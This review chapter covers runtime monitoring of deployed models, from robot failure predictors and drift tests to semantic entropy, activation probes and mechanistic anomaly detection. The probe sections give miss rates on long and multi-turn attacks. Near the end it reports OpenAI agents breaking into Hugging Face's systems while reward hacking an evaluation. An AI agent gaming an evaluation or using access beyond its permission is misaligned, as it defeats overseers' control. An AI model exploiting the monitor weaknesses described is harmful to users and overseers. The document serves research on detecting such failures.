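A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. It usually outputs a short sequence of actions at a time. Whether a sequence is good depends on what happens after it, so researchers have built monitors that predict whether the whole attempt at a task will fail.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a failure predictor that needs no examples of failure. It combines two scores. For the first, a network is trained on images from successful attempts to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. It copies poorly on unfamiliar images, so the size of the mismatch measures how unusual an image is.

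For the second score, the policy generates many action sequences for the same image, and FIPER estimates their entropy. If the robot could pass an obstacle on either side, the sequences form two tight clusters and the entropy is fairly low. If the policy is uncertain what to do, the sequences scatter and the entropy is high. FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their cut-offs.

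Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They provoked failures by changing the scenes, for example by using blocks of a different size. FIPER flagged 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the time allowed for the task. It also flagged 35% of successful attempts. When either score alone was enough to raise the alarm, the monitor flagged nearly every failure but also 95% of successes.

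These figures use cut-offs set separately for each moment, which don't limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole attempt. With cut-offs designed to limit that chance, FIPER flagged 72% of failures, 47% of the way through. It also flagged 16% of successes, which is still more than the limits of 1% to 10% that the researchers had set. The altered scenes are a likely reason, since they make test attempts differ from the calibration attempts. The researchers also used the same attempts to train the first score and to calibrate it, which the theory doesn't allow.

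An alarm raised 30% of the way through a task may still come after the robot has dropped the block. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the time of each alarm with the time the failure began, which a language model estimated from images. Their monitor, also called ReAP, has a detector that scores the current image and a predictor that estimates the image's features after the proposed actions. The monitor raises an alarm if either part does.

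On ten simulated tasks, ReAP caught 81% of failures by the policy OpenVLA and 78% of failures by another policy, π₀. On average, it raised the alarm for these failures 8% of the attempt's length before onset for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π₀. Its reported accuracy implies that it also raised false alarms on about 27% of OpenVLA's successful attempts and 5% of π₀'s. When the researchers gave the predictor actions from a different attempt at the same task, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes) fell from 76% to 67%. This is good evidence that the predictor uses the proposed actions and not just the image.

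ReAP also ran on a real two-armed robot, where its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. It transferred poorly to three simulated tasks left out of training, where its balanced accuracy was 68% even though the researchers had calibrated the cut-offs on those tasks.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured the effect of calibrating a failure monitor with data from other tasks. The monitor reads the policy's internal features at every step. They trained it only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure began, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure rather than what a failed attempt looks like. They ran 14 experiments on simulated tasks such as stacking objects and pushing buttons, holding out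 some tasks in each.

The table gives average results for a false-alarm target of 20%. Standard calibration uses only successful attempts. Joint calibration also uses failed attempts, and is used to look for a cut-off that meets a second target of catching at least 35% of failures by their onset.

| Calibration | Tasks | False alarms | Failures caught by their onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Familiar | 19% | 73% |
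| Standard | New | 37% | 62% |
| Joint | Familiar | 10% | 58% |
| Joint | New | 16% | 37% |

With standard calibration, the false-alarm rate was on target for familiar tasks but almost doubled on new ones. Joint calibration kept the average rate below 20% but missed more failures. It also produced no cut-off in 7 of the 14 experiments because the data couldn't support both targets, so its averages cover only the other 7. Producing no cut-off is more useful than producing an unreliable one, because engineers learn before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

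Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate what share of alarms would be real. If the monitor meets both targets, at least 71% of its alarms should be real. But that figure depends on the failure rate, and more than half of the calibration attempts failed. If only 5% of attempts failed, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 8% with the same targets.

In these results, an alarm counts as early even if it comes at the exact moment the failure begins, when there may be no time to prevent it. In one demonstration, the monitor raised the alarm before a simulated robot put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. The system paused the policy and moved the arm towards the correct compartment, and the robot then completed the task. The paper doesn't measure how often such corrections succeed.

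## Detecting change across a stream of inputs

Most of the monitors described so far judge one prediction, or one attempt at a task, but a series of cases can reveal a problem that no single case does. Suppose 40% of a hospital's patients are usually over 75, so an 80-year-old is not unusual. If 60 of the next 100 patients are over 75, the mix has almost certainly changed, because the probability of seeing at least 60 by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. If the model is less accurate for older patients, its average accuracy will fall, even though it is as accurate as before for each kind of patient.

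### Changed inputs and changed answers

In this example only the inputs changed. The correct answer for a given input can also change, which researchers call concept shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, from a patient's age. If a new strain of microbe is especially severe in children, a child's risk of sepsis rises, but the ages of arriving patients may stay the same.

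A monitor without labels can't detect this change. The ages it receives have the same distribution before and after the new strain appears, so it is no more likely to raise an alarm afterwards, whatever it computes from them. The model's predictions don't help, because the model computes them from the same ages. Adding more inputs, such as blood pressure, helps only if their distribution changes when the strain appears.

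Engineers can use unlabelled inputs to detect a change in the correct answers if they assume something about its cause. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes label shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of other patients. If 10% of patients have sepsis, 26% of all patients have the symptom, and 31% of those have sepsis. If an outbreak doubles the share with sepsis to 20%, 32% have the symptom, and half of those have sepsis. An engineer who assumes label shift can use the rise from 26% to 32% to work out the size of the outbreak. Without that assumption, the rise could just as well come from a harmless infection that causes the same symptom.

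### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. For drift, one set is a reference sample of earlier inputs and the other is a recent batch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the probability of pneumonia that a model assigns. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = max_z |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

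F(z) is the share of cases with a value of z or less. If 60% of earlier predictions but only 35% of recent ones were at or below 0.2, the gap at 0.2 is 0.25. A largest gap of 0.25 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time with 100 cases in each sample, but often with 20 in each.

A model with ten classes outputs ten probabilities, so engineers can run a separate test on each. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, they can apply the Bonferroni correction and raise an alarm only if at least one test gives a p-value below 0.5%.

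Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It uses a similarity function that is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If cases have an average similarity of 0.5 within each sample but 0.3 across samples, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. To judge whether that is large, software repeatedly pools the two samples, splits them at random and recomputes MMD². If 9 of 999 random splits give a value of at least 0.4, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01.

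In the influential *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests. They altered sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in ways such as adding noise, rotating images and removing images from one class, and they varied what the test compared. One option was a domain classifier, a network trained to distinguish recent inputs from earlier ones. If it does better than chance on inputs it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each option detected, by the number of recent images.

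| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Codes from an untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The model's predicted classes only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| A domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best results came from applying a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the monitored model's probabilities for each class. This is convenient because a classifier already produces those probabilities. However, small changes took many images to detect. With a batch of 100 images, the best method detected a shift 64% of the time when it affected all of them, but only 25% of the time when it affected 10%.

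The tests also detected harmless changes. They flagged the standard split of the handwritten digits into training and test images, which should have been random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly more to the right, with no serious effect on accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports the same problem with tabular data. On four datasets where accuracy had not dropped materially, all five standard shift detectors separated old from new inputs with an AUROC of at least 0.9. This happens because accuracy depends only on how often the model meets inputs it gets wrong. If a model is right on 95% of inputs, the mix within that 95% can change completely without adding errors.

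Rabanser and colleagues suggest asking an expert to label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on those inputs. This still requires labels, but far fewer than checking every input would.

### Why daily testing causes false alarms

If a two-sample test has a 5% false-alarm rate, that rate applies to each run. If a hospital runs an independent test every morning, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Over a year, the hospital should expect about 18 false alarms.

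Repeating a standard test as data arrives raises the chance of a false alarm, even if each test includes all the earlier data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a test with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The rate was as intended when they applied the test once to each series of data, but when they repeated it as data arrived, the share of series with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

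Engineers can divide a total allowed false-alarm probability among the tests, but later tests then get very little. One scheme gives the nth test a share proportional to 1/n². With a total of 10%, the first test gets about 6.1%, the tenth 0.061% and the thirtieth 0.007%. If the tests run daily, a change that begins in the second month would need very strong evidence to trigger an alarm.

### Tests by betting

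A betting test accumulates evidence and allows an alarm at any time. It takes a series of conformal p-values, which rank how unusual each case is and are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as the cases are exchangeable. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that small p-values will be more common than that. After each case, one simple rule updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × 0.5/√p

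A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.1 = 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the wealth by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

If nothing has changed, the game is fair, because the average of 0.5/√p over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1. The gambler's expected wealth therefore stays at 1. If the chance of ever reaching 100 were more than 1%, the gambler could stop on reaching it and have an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. The method is called a conformal test martingale because "martingale" is the mathematical term for a fair game of this kind.

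The guarantee also requires the p-values to be independent when nothing has changed. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, achieve this by ranking each new case among all cases so far and breaking ties at random. The gambler must also base bets only on past p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a martingale based on the full data must stay constant under exchangeability, so it could never provide any evidence.

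The square-root rule increases the wealth only when p-values are small. If every p-value were between 0.9 and 1, the data would clearly have changed, but the rule would nearly halve the wealth each time. Vovk and colleagues instead spread the wealth over three strategies: betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting.

A larger difficulty is that a gambler who keeps betting against a true hypothesis usually loses. With the square-root rule, 100 ordinary p-values typically reduce the wealth from 1 to about one 240-millionth. If a change then begins, it takes 12 p-values of 0.01 to get back to 1. Vovk and colleagues therefore adapt an older method, CUSUM, which divides the present wealth by its lowest past value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a threshold. Earlier losses then no longer delay the alarm, but the guarantee is weaker. With a threshold of 10,000, a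 false alarm will eventually occur, but the average wait for one is at least 10,000 cases.

They tested the methods on models that predict a wine's quality score, training and calibrating the models on white wines and then switching to red. With the alarm set at a wealth of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest (a collection of decision trees). These tests used each model's prediction errors, so they needed every wine's true score. A test that used only the distance from each wine's chemical measurements to those of the training wines needed no scores and was the fastest, taking 29 wines. However, its alarm shows only that the wines are different, which doesn't necessarily mean the predictions are worse.

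In some runs the wealth stopped growing after several hundred red wines, because by then the reference set contained so many of them that they were no longer unusual.

### Looking only for harmful change

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose a model made errors on 10% of 1,000 labelled cases before release. Because of chance, its true error rate might be as high as 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm once its lower limit for the error rate in use exceeds 17.5%. It recalculates this limit after every labelled case, using a method related to betting that keeps the limit valid under constant checking.

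The test was applied to a digit classifier with several kinds of distorted images. Moving the digits sideways reduced accuracy the most and was the only distortion tested that was consistently harmful, even though it looks harmless to people.

This approach works for any kind of change, including concept shift. It needs true labels for at least some cases, though they may arrive late. Those cases must be representative of the rest, and there must be a limit to how bad a single error can be. It can be slow to detect a change, because the version for gradual drift tests the average error since monitoring began. If a model makes 10% errors on its first 1,000 cases and 30% afterwards, the average takes about 333 more cases to pass 15%. Starting a new test at every step avoids this, but then false alarms will eventually occur.

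Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more out of a few labels by having a second model label the remaining cases. The true labels then correct for that model's mistakes:

estimated error = (error on unlabelled cases, judged by the second model) + (true error on labelled cases) − (error on labelled cases, judged by the second model)

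Suppose the second model estimates the error at 12% on the unlabelled cases and 11% on the labelled ones, but the true error on the labelled cases is 15%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. Because of this correction, the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the second model is, although a more accurate one leads to earlier alarms.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the new monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step as the images became noisier. The average error crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only true labels. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm during the test. With a language model that answered questions, the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. These gains are modest, and the false-alarm allowance was a generous 25%, so a stricter allowance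 would lengthen every delay.

*WATCH* keeps the betting test but tries to ignore harmless changes in the inputs. It reweights the calibration cases to match current inputs, so that the gambler wins only if the predictions are off by more than the new mix can explain. A separate betting test checks the inputs alone. In the sepsis example, the two tests together can distinguish three situations:

| Change in the patients | Test of inputs alone | Weighted test | Diagnosis |
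|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, a group the data cover well | Detects a change | No alarm | Harmless change in inputs |
| Much older patients than in the data | Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too different for weighting to help |
| A new strain that is severe in children | Detects no change | Alarm | Concept shift |

On medical spending data, an ordinary betting test raised an alarm about a shift that had made the model's prediction intervals more reliable, but the weighted test did not. Prinster and colleagues found that, under concept shift on three datasets, the weighted test took 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. The ordinary betting test was about as fast as the weighted test, so the benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

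The weighted test needs the correct answer for every case it uses. It also assumes that engineers can estimate the weights accurately, and a bad estimate can itself cause an alarm. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their proof by adding the assumption that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order.

### Estimating errors without labels

Methods that use no labels have to assume more. One approach assumes that the model is calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence, for example, are right 90% of the time. If the model's average confidence falls from 90% to 80%, its accuracy has probably fallen by about as much. But drift can make the model miscalibrated. Guan and colleagues describe how a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis would underestimate the risk at one where 20% do. They also cite a study in which seven models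 for predicting kidney injury continued to rank patients well over nine years, but their probabilities became less accurate.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* presents D3M, which uses disagreement between predictive models to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. D3M performed well on standard benchmarks and on a large set of hospital records. The method works only if disagreement rises when accuracy falls. Under a pure concept shift, the models still receive the same kinds of inputs, so they disagree no more than before, even if all of them have become wrong.

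A third option is to reproduce the observed change on older data that already have labels and measure the model's accuracy there. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that this requires knowing where the change came from. If average blood sugar readings rise, the patients may be sicker, or a laboratory may have switched units. The model may need retraining if the patients are sicker, but a switch in units only requires converting the readings. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two sources separately generally improved the estimates of accuracy and of how much a repair would help. The method can reproduce only changes that show up in the data, so it would also miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

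### A medical case: chest X-rays and COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) replayed 239,235 chest X-rays taken by a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. The monitored model looked for 14 kinds of finding, such as pneumonia. From March 2020, many X-rays showed hazy patches in both lungs because of COVID-19. Such patches had been uncommon before. Meanwhile, fewer patients came in with other diseases.

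The monitor compared 500 recent X-rays with 500 earlier ones by applying MMD to autoencoder features combined with the model's outputs. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but only after a delay, which the paper does not quantify. Some delay was inevitable because each sample came from a period of at least 30 days. Meanwhile, the model's average AUROC stayed about the same.

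By that measure, the drift had not harmed the model's performance. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the model's failure to identify it did not lower its score. The labels also came from software that extracted them from radiologists' reports, and drift can make such software less accurate too.

Kore and colleagues argue that drift is worth detecting even when measured accuracy is stable, because the measurement can become outdated. Suppose a hospital checks a model every month on 90 men and 10 women, in proportion to its patients. If the error rate is 8% for men and 20% for women, the measured error is 9.2%. If the patient population shifts to 90% women, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%.

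The monitor's sensitivity varied widely in further tests with artificial changes. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. With samples of 500, it did not detect even large increases in the share of men. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The researchers also did not correct for repeated testing, so some alarms in a long series could be due to chance.

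In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. A test on the model's outputs with a 14-day moving window detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and lockdown. When they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, they found no shift, which suggests that the long window had averaged it out.

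Accuracy did fall after some of the changes they studied. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two common blood tests, the AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases dropped by 0.12. They report that during the pandemic, a model retrained after each drift alarm had an AUROC 0.44 higher than one left unchanged. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, and guessing would score 0.5. This gap is much larger than the drop after the blood-test changes, so it needs confirmation from other hospitals.

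Both studies replayed old records, so neither shows whether staff would have acted on an alarm in time. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, but only nine of them evaluate it in live use.

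## Monitoring language models and agents

All three ideas of what counts as ordinary are hard to apply to language models. Developers train these models on vast collections of text and often don't disclose the contents, so a company that builds a product on another company's model can't check whether a request resembles the training data. Resemblance would be a poor guide anyway, because people have good reasons to ask for things nobody has asked for before, such as an explanation of a tax form written as song lyrics.

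The definition of model scope assumes one correct answer Ω(x) for each input, but a request for a summary has many acceptable answers. It also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. An ODD for a general assistant would have to include almost any topic. The nearest equivalent is a usage policy, which lists what the model must not help with.

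### Rare wording and wrong answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability, so a monitor can calculate an answer's surprisal with almost no extra computation. Suppose that two people ask a model for the capital of Kazakhstan and get different answers, and that each word is one token.

| Answer | Probability of each word | Surprisal | Surprisal per word |
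|---|---|---|---|
| "Astana holds that distinction" | 0.3, 0.02, 0.5, 0.4 | 9.7 bits | 2.4 bits |
| "It is Almaty" | 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.6 bits | 0.9 bits |

Astana is correct, and Almaty has not been the capital since 1997. Yet the correct answer has the higher surprisal, even when averaged over its length. More than half of its surprisal (5.6 bits) comes from "holds", an unusual way to continue the sentence that has nothing to do with geography. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that uncertainty about tokens is an unreliable sign of error because paraphrases use different tokens for the same meaning.

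### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. The monitor computes it in three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller language model judges whether one answer follows from another, and two answers belong together if each follows from the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p(c) is the share of answers in group c:

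semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Suppose the model answers the question about Kazakhstan ten times, in ten different wordings. Seven answers name Astana and three name Almaty. The semantic entropy is

−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

If all ten answers had named Astana, the entropy of their meanings would have been 0. The entropy of the exact wordings would be log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish a model that is unsure of the capital from one that varies only its phrasing.

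Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a fuller test of it in *Nature* in 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result, reporting that the method detected confabulations and also worked on previously unseen questions. Confabulations are wrong and arbitrary answers, so the model may well give a different one next time. The method needs no labelled examples of errors, which makes it attractive for deployed systems.

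Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats. If the model had answered Almaty all ten times, the entropy would also have been 0. An ensemble has the same weakness when its members learn the same mistake, but the risk is greater with semantic entropy because all the answers come from one model.

Long answers need a different version, because two biographies of the same person will rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that checks a single claim against 25 other answers from the same model. The monitor sorts these answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then computes the entropy of the three groups. If 15 support the claim, 5 contradict it and 5 do neither, the entropy is 1.37 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. The entropy is 0 if all 25 support the claim, but also if all 25 contradict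 it, so an engineer who uses this version should also check which way the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, a related 2023 method, avoids this problem by directly testing whether the other answers support the claim.

By 2026, semantic entropy had become a baseline for newer methods. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares against it and five other methods, and describes it as stronger than token entropy when answers paraphrase each other. Implementations of semantic entropy vary, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements, weights each answer by its probability instead of counting answers equally, and groups answers with a different model than the standard one.

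The main practical drawback is that ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and grouping them takes more. Several later methods aim to get a similar signal with less computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes semantic entropy probes, from 2024, which are meant to keep the quality of detection without repeated answers, and detectors from 2025 that check long texts with a simple classifier on the model's internal states. A company without access to those states can compute token entropy with a second, open model. But as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, and the two models may have learned different things.

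### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that engineers train on the internal states of the monitored model. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers h, its activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

For example, if h is (2, −1), the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is 82%.

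Distance scores on activations need only ordinary examples, while a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. However, a probe can ignore unusual inputs that are harmless. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that look for conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. After training on synthetic conversations, the probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on several real-world datasets unlike the training data, about as good as a medium-sized language model used as the monitor.

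Probes, like many other scores based on activations, need little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check the same requests. Google DeepMind, where they work, has used the findings to deploy probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

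Kramár and colleagues studied the difficulty of monitoring long prompts. A prompt can contain a million tokens, and the monitor has to combine all their scores into one decision. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each with a score of 4, in a prompt of 100,000 tokens whose other tokens score −2. The average is −1.99, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead would find the request, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. As a compromise, the probe they selected takes a weighted average of the scores within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

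The table compares several probes with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that was instructed to classify each prompt. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. Except where noted, the probes were trained only on short prompts.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
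|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The two standard designs looked sound in tests on short prompts but missed nearly everything on long ones. Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The new design did almost as well without training on long prompts. Conversations that become harmful over several turns remained difficult. The selected probe missed about twice as many of these as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, even though the probe's training data included such conversations.

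Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by using the probe for clear cases and the language model for the uncertain 8%. The error estimates overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving in computing cost.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over consecutive tokens, so one odd token can't raise an alarm. The system uses less than a fortieth of the computation needed for a language model to check every exchange.

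When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, whereas the previous system had refused 0.38%. False alarms were therefore rare, even if every flagged exchange was harmless. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed. For that, Cunningham and colleagues rely on more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, in which nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

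### A probe for long tasks

A single label for a whole conversation is of limited use when a model works for hours, because the harmful part may be one step among hundreds. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided recorded tasks into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. Their probe monitors Beam, a language model made by their employer, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for a token can depend on what came earlier.

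The probe's alarm threshold was set so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless recordings in a validation set. On test recordings, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless recordings. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7% with its threshold set the same way.

This comparison favours the probe, which had trained on about a million labelled chunks from the same sources as the test, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions and one attempt per chunk. The labels came from a language model that answered a series of questions about each chunk. When its answers pointed to different verdicts, the researchers left the chunk unlabelled and excluded it from both training and testing, so the test omits many of the borderline cases that would be hardest to judge.

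Tests on other data give a better idea of how the probe would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Alfano and colleagues tested it at the same threshold on CyberSecEval, a public set of short cybersecurity requests.

| Monitor | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 2.3% |

The probe's large lead disappeared. It caught slightly more harmful requests but raised about twice as many false alarms, and the language models did better when false alarms had to be rare. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, however, the probe flagged only 0.56%, compared with the 5% allowed in validation. Both results make sense because the validation recordings were deliberately difficult, but they show that a threshold chosen on one kind of traffic can produce a different false-alarm rate on another.

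The probe slowed Beam slightly. Beam ran on four graphics processors, and users received each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once, running the probe on the same processors reduced the amount of text generated by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20% because the fifth processor generated no text. Sharing the four processors is therefore the better choice unless the delay matters a great deal.

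### Known failures and unfamiliar ones

A probe detects the kind of failure shown in its training examples. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe to detect cyber misuse, so there is no reason to expect it to react to dangerous medical advice. They write that extending it to another area, such as biological weapons, would take new training data, a new policy and new tests.

Developers can add probes as they discover new failures. One recent target is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by cheating. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, found a clear signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking and trained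 probes to detect it. But developers can train such a probe only after someone has recognized the type of failure and collected examples of it.

A monitor that flags anything unusual has no such requirement, but it also flags a request for a sea shanty about taxes. This is a severe problem for a general assistant, because unusual requests are common and most are harmless.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

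Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid this problem by looking for unusual internal processes instead of unusual requests. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set out the idea in 2022. The monitor flags an output if the process that produced it differs from the processes behind normal outputs.

Suppose a model marks children's sums. It normally adds the numbers and compares its result with the child's, but during training it also learned to write "correct" whenever the child's name is Bob. If Bob writes 2 + 3 = 5, the request is ordinary and the mark is right, so checking the input or the output would reveal no problem. But the model based the mark on Bob's name instead of adding the numbers, and it will also mark his wrong sums correct. A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag the model's mark on 2 + 3 = 5. It should not flag a sum in Roman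 numerals, however rare, if the model converts the numbers and adds them as usual.

The monitor only has to detect that the process is unusual, not explain it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents this as the method's practical advantage, because nobody can yet fully work out how a large model computes its answers. Researchers can then examine the flagged case with slower methods.

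Engineers record a model's activations on examples they trust, then flag new cases whose activations differ too much. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors on models deliberately trained to behave differently in certain contexts, so that the researchers knew which outputs were anomalous. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous outputs well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. The researchers conclude that the technique may be good enough where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

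One reason for the mixed results may be that current tools don't observe processes directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that existing methods can identify which features of a model are active but not which mechanism, or piece of computation, is using them. In the example, the name "Bob" activates the same features whether the model ignores it or bases its verdict on it. Roman numerals activate unusual features even when the model adds them normally. A detector that measures only how unusual the activations are could therefore get both cases wrong, accepting Bob's sum and flagging the Roman numerals.

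### Reading an agent's actions and reasoning

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running code, searching the web and sending messages. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such systems before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended, based on its actions, outputs and other evidence. The purpose of monitoring is to detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies. AISI's definition suits agents better than model scope does because it compares behaviour with what people intended and doesn't require a single correct answer.

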